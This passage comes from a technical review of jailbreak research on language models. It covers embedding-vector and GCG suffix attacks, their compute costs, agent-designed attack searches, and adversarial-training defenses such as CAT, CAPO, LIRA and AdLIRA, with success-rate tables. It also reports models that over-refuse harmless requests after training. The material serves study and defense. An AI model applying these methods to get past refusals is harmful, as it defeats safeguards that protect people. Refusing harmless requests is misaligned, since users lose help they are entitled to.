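After 60 seconds, the new method had succeeded on 87% of requests and GCG on 83%, measured by checking for refusal phrases. GCG ran at 0.3 iterations per second, so it had completed only about 18 iterations by then, which is further evidence that it needs far fewer than 500 steps on a weakly defended model. Geisler and colleagues still found it much harder to find effective text than effective mixtures. They sometimes had to run many iterations before the rounded text improved, and an embedding attack doesn't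 have this delay.

Ciosek and colleagues instead reduce the computation needed for each gradient. They fit a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal values at an intermediate layer. The attack can then stop the forward pass at that layer and skip the backward pass. They measured the benefit for embedding attacks that take a single signed step and keep the change within a small limit, using HarmBench requests that the models refused without an attack.

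| Model | Success rate, exact gradient | Success rate, predicted gradient | Successes per second, exact | Successes per second, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 6.8% | 0.65 | 4.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 18.6% | 15.4% | 1.37 | 7.28 |

On Qwen3, using the predicted gradient halved the success rate but allowed about twelve times as many attempts per second. This would suit someone who needs many adversarial inputs, for instance to train a model on them, and doesn't mind which requests they come from, but not someone who wants an answer to one particular request. These success rates are a poor guide to how well the unrestricted attack works, since it can move its vectors much further and takes many steps.

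Fitting the formula also takes time, between 159 and 260 seconds in one test on Qwen2.5 3B. The faster attacks would make up that time only after about 1,300 to 2,100 attempts, which is more than a single pass through HarmBench. The speeds also exclude the time to generate answers. Each attempt on Qwen3 already took only a fifth of a second with an exact gradient, so the saving would matter much less to someone who had to read or judge every answer.

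With GCG, predicted gradients produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second in the tests where the attack worked at all. This speedup probably wouldn't carry over to a standard run, where testing candidates takes nearly all the time and computing gradients takes only 1%. Ciosek and colleagues' version of GCG completed an attack in about five to ten seconds, compared with over 1,300 in the NeurIPS study, so it must have done much less testing.

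AI agents have also started to improve text searches. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly wrote a new search algorithm, tested it and used the results to write the next one. They had access to 33 published methods, and every method could use up to 100,000 trillion operations per attack on models of this size. The task was to make a model write ten randomly chosen tokens, so the meaning of the target could not help the search.

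Averaged over five models, GCG reached a loss of 4.43 and the best published method reached 3.23. Automatically tuning the published methods' settings lowered the best loss to 2.51, and the best agent-written algorithms reached 1.85. On Llama 2 7B, though, those algorithms did worse than a tuned version of GCG. The agents mostly combined and adjusted existing ideas, and *Claudini* treats the results as a lower limit on what such research could achieve.

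These results show that GCG is no longer the strongest text search, so a study that compares an embedding attack only with GCG will overstate the attack's advantage. But the new algorithms got their better results from a fixed amount of computation, about 3,500 times that of nine embedding steps. *Claudini* did not test how little computation they need to get past a refusal, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

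### Fine-tuning

In the NeurIPS study, Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for 50 steps on 100 harmful conversations, after which it complied with 88.8% of new HarmBench requests. A universal embedding attack matched this rate after 9 iterations and reached 91.6% after 20, using less memory and no examples of harmful answers. The iteration counts don't show which method needs less computation, because each tuning step used ten examples, while the universal attack's formula averages over all of its roughly 100 training requests. Nine iterations could therefore involve more examples than all of the fine-tuning.

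### What the cheaper attack gives up

GCG needs more computation than the embedding attack, but it produces a text suffix, which an attacker can also try on other models. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that suffixes optimized on one open-weight model succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests to another, Qwen3 8B, without any search on Qwen3 8B itself. The embedding attack's speed doesn't directly help an attacker whose target accepts only text.

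The vectors can still reduce the computation needed to produce a text jailbreak, because the attacked model can write one. When Schwinn and colleagues had an attacked Llama 2 model write jailbreaks, they generated 200 for each new request, one at each iteration of a universal attack. Without the attack, the model generally declined to write any. If writing a jailbreak and answering it each take about as much computation as a 256-token answer from Llama 3.1 8B, 200 attempts would take about 1,500 trillion operations per request. That is about a hundredth of the computation in a 500-step GCG run, not counting the judge or the computation used to find the vectors, which is shared across requests.

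## Training models to resist the attack

Filters around a model give little protection against an embedding attack. GCG's suffixes are usually unreadable, so a host can catch them by checking how improbable a prompt's text is, as Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *SecPO*. An embedding attack doesn't have to produce improbable text. The vectors attacked in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* still rounded to the text of the original request, which a prompt filter could reject only for its topic. An output filter could recognize a harmful answer regardless of the input. But an attacker who runs the model themselves can omit both filters, so any resistance has to be in the weights.

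An attacker who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, and Easley and Farquhar acknowledge in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* that their defense doesn't stop this. Training a model to resist the attack therefore matters most when a provider hosts it and users can send only text or vectors.

### An attack inside the training loop

Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the current model and trains it to refuse despite the attack. Mazeika and colleagues applied it to a chat model with R2D2, a method that uses GCG suffixes as the attacks. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced the suffixes with changes to the request's embedding vectors. This is continuous adversarial training, and the paper's main algorithm is named CAT.

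Each round has an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop leaves the weights $\theta$ alone and runs the distance-limited attack described earlier. In ten steps with the signed update, it looks for the change $\delta^{*}$ to the vectors $E(x)$ of a harmful request that makes a harmful answer $y$ most likely, without moving any vector further than $\epsilon$. The outer loop then holds $\delta^{*}$ fixed and updates the weights:

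$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta\big(r \mid E(x) + \delta^{*}\big)}_{\text{refuse}} + \underbrace{\log p_\theta\big(y \mid E(x) + \delta^{*}\big)}_{\text{avoid the harmful answer}}\Big] \; + \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(a \mid u)}_{\text{stay useful}}\Big]$$

Here $r$ is always the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that", $u$ is an ordinary request, and $a$ is its answer. In the kitten example, the inner loop might raise the probability of "Sure" to 0.8, and the outer loop would then change the weights so that "Sorry" became likely again with the same altered vectors. Those vectors would no longer work well, so the next round would need a new attack.

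The middle term has no lower limit, which can cause trouble. Cutting the harmful answer's probability from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the loss by 6.9, even though the model was already very unlikely to write that answer. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate training, and that models stopped answering ordinary requests when it was pushed too low. They therefore almost switch the term off once it reaches a set value, and use seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

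They also tested a variant, CAPO, that needs no ordinary examples. It compares the attacked model with the original model, and looks at how much the odds of refusing rather than giving the harmful answer have changed. If $h$ is the logarithm of that change, the loss is

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the loss is lowest at $h = 2$, where the odds of refusing are about 7.4 times what they were. A larger $h$ raises the loss, so training doesn't push the model to become ever more certain.

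CAPO computes the original model's odds on the request without the attack, because training was unstable otherwise. Chen and colleagues later did the same in their defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They argue that the original model behaves badly on attacked inputs, so training shouldn't keep the new model close to that behavior.

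### What the inner loop costs

The inner loop runs for every harmful example in every round, so the method is practical only if the loop takes little computation. R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to update one suffix, while ten embedding steps need 20. Over a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. CAPO therefore uses 299 times less computation than R2D2, which is their headline figure, and CAT uses about 700 times less. The saving on a single example is a factor of 128.5, so some of the difference comes from shorter runs with smaller batches.

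In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang report that CAT took 13 to 17 minutes on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They tuned only small add-on matrices, which also saves time. By contrast, *MixAT* (2025) reports that R2D2 takes more than 100 GPU-hours on a model with 7 billion weights.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) provides newer estimates. The table shows the number of operations per training step, in trillions. Latent adversarial training is closely related to CAT, but it changes the vectors between two of the model's layers instead of the embedding vectors.

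| Model | R2D2 | CAT | Latent adversarial training | He and colleagues' cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,750 | 185 | 167 | 140 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 331 | 76 | 66 | 39 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 162 | 32 | 29 | 20 |

CAT needs 20 times less computation than R2D2 on the largest model, but only four or five times less on the other two. These ratios are far below 128.5, partly because this version of R2D2 keeps a pool of earlier attacks and refreshes it, and partly because the totals include the weight updates. He and colleagues trained classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, so their operation counts are more likely than their success rates to apply to chat models.

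Even with continuous attacks, the inner loop takes about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. He et al. reduce this by attacking a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons removed from some of its layers, and using the result on the full model. Combined with weight updates that need less computation, this saves 29.6% of the computation on average. But GCG's success rate on the trained classifier rises from 2% to 15% on Llama and from 14% to 33% on Pythia. When they removed half of the neurons on Pythia, GCG succeeded 89% of the time, so the training attack has to work well on the full model to be useful.

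Xhonneux and colleagues tried a simpler way to reduce computation, taking one large inner step instead of ten small ones. On Gemma 2B, GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points with one step and by 52.5 with ten. That difference is only four of the 40 test requests, but one step was evidently enough to get most of the benefit.

Developers who can afford it can still train on text attacks. Chen and colleagues did this for prompt injection in 2026, using a second language model to search for the attacks. In a test that allowed 800 tries per task, attackers succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against the resulting model and 78.8% against the best earlier defended model. Chen and colleagues released their generated attacks so that other developers wouldn't have to repeat the search.

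### Gains against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained only on altered vectors would also resist text attacks. They tested each model on 40 HarmBench requests and on 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style, such as "Tell me a story". The table shows the results before and after training.

| Model and method | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
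|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% |

GCG became much less effective on every model. At least for CAPO, the attack in the inner loop was responsible, since the same training on Gemma without it reduced GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points. PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, still worked on most requests to Mistral, and it worked as often as before on Phi-3-mini trained with CAT.

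The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but would answer "Could you please tell me a story?", and it treated harmful requests the same way. It had apparently learned to refuse requests because of their phrasing. Most of the models trained on vectors did much better on this test, but CAT made Phi-3-mini refuse about a third of the harmless requests.

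Models trained with CAT often fail to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. *MixAT* tested this on XSTest, a set of such requests. After CAT training, the share that Llama 3 8B answered fell from 98% to 48.4%, and the share that Zephyr 7B answered fell from 98.8% to about 50%.

Fu and Wang found larger losses in general usefulness, which they measured by counting how often a judge model rated each model's answers to ordinary requests above those of an older OpenAI model.

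| Model | GCG success | Wins on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 91% → 16% |
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 77% → 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 86% → 46% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 87% → 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 91% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 64% → 42% |

In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, Mistral lost less than four points on a standard multiple-choice exam. The two teams used different settings, so their models are not the same. A multiple-choice test can also miss this sort of damage, as Xhonneux and colleagues warn, because the model only has to pick an answer and the usual procedure leaves out the chat template. When they put 5,700 exam questions inside the template, a trained Zephyr model refused 217 of them and the R2D2 model refused 308.

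### Why altered vectors help against text at all

The inner loop stays close to the original request. For Mistral, ten steps of 0.0001 can move a vector of 4,096 numbers by at most 0.064, about half the average vector length estimated earlier. A token vector of the same length at 60 degrees to the original would be a full vector length away. The training protects against suffixes made of different words, even though it probably never includes vectors that amount to different words.

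Fu and Wang offer a theoretical explanation. They study a one-layer model without the usual nonlinear parts, which reads $N$ worked examples of a numerical problem and predicts the answer to another. An attacker can change $M$ of the examples by a distance of up to $\rho$ each. After training with embedding changes of size up to $\epsilon$, the model's expected error under this attack is at most

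$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the first term smaller, so larger changes to the embeddings in training give a better guarantee against changes to the input itself. But this is an upper limit on the error, not the error itself, and the last term doesn't shrink. The inputs in the simplified model are also continuous, so the proof doesn't deal with the jump from one word to another.

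The formula suggests keeping the singular values similar to each other, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their spread. With this penalty, Vicuna won 65% of the comparisons on ordinary requests, up from 37%, though GCG succeeded slightly more often. But the penalty doesn't help every model. Llama 3.1's share of wins fell further, from 46% to 30%.

*MixAT* tested more directly how far the protection extends by running a range of text attacks on 40 requests and counting a request as broken if at least one attack worked. This count is strict because adding attacks can only raise it. The table shows four ways of training Zephyr 7B, which failed on every request before this training.

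| Inputs used in training | Requests broken by at least one attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Altered vectors only (CAT) | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Persuasive rephrasings only | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Some batches of each | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Rephrasings with altered vectors | 15.0% | 74.0% |

After CAT, GCG succeeded on 12.5% of requests and PAIR on 55%. After training on rephrasings alone, GCG succeeded on 55% and PAIR on 15%. Training on altered vectors thus seems to protect mainly against odd suffixes, while training on rephrasings protects against other rephrasings. Starting the inner loop from a rephrased request combines the two methods, but models trained this way don't always answer harmless requests. Llama 3 8B answered only 40% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

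### Changing how the model represents a request

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (September 2025), Easley and Farquhar argue that ordinary refusal training changes what a model does with a harmful request but hardly changes how its layers represent the request, so a new attack can still produce a harmful answer from the same representation in another way. Their method, LIRA, is meant to make the representation that later layers receive for a disguised request resemble the one for a plain request that the model already refuses.

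Suppose a model refuses the plain kitten request $b$ with the words $r$, but answers a jailbroken version $m$. LIRA trains it to give the refusal the same probabilities in both cases:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{(m,b,r) \in C} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\theta_0}(b, r)\,\|\,f_{\theta}(m, r)\big)$$

$C$ is the set of training examples, $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original model, and $f_\theta$ is the model being trained. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero if they are identical. A similar loss keeps the model's behavior the same on ordinary requests.

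The loss compares probabilities in the answer, so the model could lower it by changing only how it writes answers. To prevent this, Easley and Farquhar block the parts of the weights' gradient that come from processing the answer's tokens, leaving only the parts that come from processing the request's tokens.

An adversarial version, AdLIRA, uses the first third of the model's layers as an attacker. Training alternates between these layers, which learn to bring the harmful answer back, and the middle third, which learns to restore the refusal. The attacker must keep the model working on ordinary requests, but it has no distance limit like $\epsilon$.

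Easley and Farquhar then ran the embedding attack described earlier, which can change every vector in the request. They also ran PEZ, a gradient-based search for real tokens, with ten tries per request. The table shows the attacks' success rates. Gradient difference is a simpler defense that makes harmful answers less likely and ordinary ones more likely.

| Defense | Embedding attack, Gemma 2 9B | Embedding attack, Llama 3.1 8B | PEZ, Gemma 2 9B |
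|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 95.3% | 93.8% | 57.1% |
| Gradient difference | 93.9% | 57.8% | 44.5% |
| Circuit breaking | 93.7% | 65.6% | 22.2% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 40.6% | 19.0% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 28.1% | 1.5% |

On Gemma, AdLIRA blocked about half of the attacks when the attacker could change every number in each vector. The other defenses blocked fewer even when the attacker could change only one number in 32. LIRA and AdLIRA models refused less than 1% of benign requests and did about as well as before on a general exam. But the benign requests came from the same collection as the training data, so they are an easier test than XSTest.

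### What a restricted test can show

The attacker in this table ignored gradient entries below a small threshold, which made it weaker than a real attacker even when it controlled every number. Without this restriction, the attacks almost always succeeded, though Easley and Farquhar give no figures for that case.

The restriction makes it possible to compare defenses, because a test that every model fails can't rank them. On both models, AdLIRA resisted the restricted attack much better than the alternatives. But the ranking might depend on the restriction. If a defense makes the gradients smaller without removing the harmful inputs, more entries fall below the threshold and the attack changes fewer numbers. The defense would then look strong, even though an attacker without the threshold could still break it. Testing with PEZ doesn't rule this out because PEZ also follows gradients, and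 Easley and Farquhar left out attacks that work by rephrasing. Reporting how many gradient entries the threshold removed for each defense would help check this.

The threshold also makes it hard to compare models. With AdLIRA, the embedding attack succeeded 9.6% of the time on Gemma 2 2B and 49.2% of the time on the 9B version, but the threshold for the smaller model was five times as high. The defense also lowered the smaller model's score on the general exam by 5.9 points.

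Limits on the size of the change are less arbitrary for attacks on images, because people can't see a small enough change. *AdversariaLLM* notes that attacks on language models have no such natural limit, because a real attacker can usually write almost anything.

Resisting a restricted attack doesn't guarantee resistance to text attacks either. An unrestricted attack can reach the vectors of any text of the same length, but an attack that stays near the original request, or changes only some of the numbers, can't reach most other words. It may still have many options, since picking one of 128,000 tokens takes 17 bits of information, while 112 freely chosen two-byte numbers hold 1,792 bits. But those options still exclude most other words, which may be why the text attack PAIR succeeded on 77.5% of requests to the Mistral model trained with CAT.

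### When the attack has no limits

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked their own trained models without limiting how far the embeddings could move, and the loss on the harmful target fell to zero for all of them. They ran this attack to check that training had not just made the gradients useless. If the attack had failed, that would have suggested that it was stuck, not that the model was safe. They report the loss rather than judgments of the answers, so the result shows that the models would begin to comply but not how useful their answers would be. When attacks stayed within the distance used in training, the trained models resisted them better than the original models did.

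Easley and Farquhar's finding extends this to other defenses, including AdLIRA. In the NeurIPS study by Schwinn and colleagues, universal vectors also worked on most new requests to models hardened with circuit breaking. None of these methods has produced a model that nobody with its weights can jailbreak.

An unrestricted embedding attack is a worst-case test of a model's resistance to attackers who can send only text. A model that withstood every vector input would also withstand every text input, but a failure doesn't show that any text would work. For example, Xhonneux and colleagues broke models with unrestricted embedding attacks, but GCG, a text attack, succeeded on between 0% and 17.5% of requests to the same models.

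Embedding attacks can therefore be a good training signal even though the worst case is unsolved. Across several versions of Gemma, Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. Their $p$-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points, so the exact correlation means little. But a strong correlation fits the large drops in GCG's success rate across all five model families they trained. For attacks that rephrase the request, the evidence favors adding text attacks to the training, as *MixAT* does.
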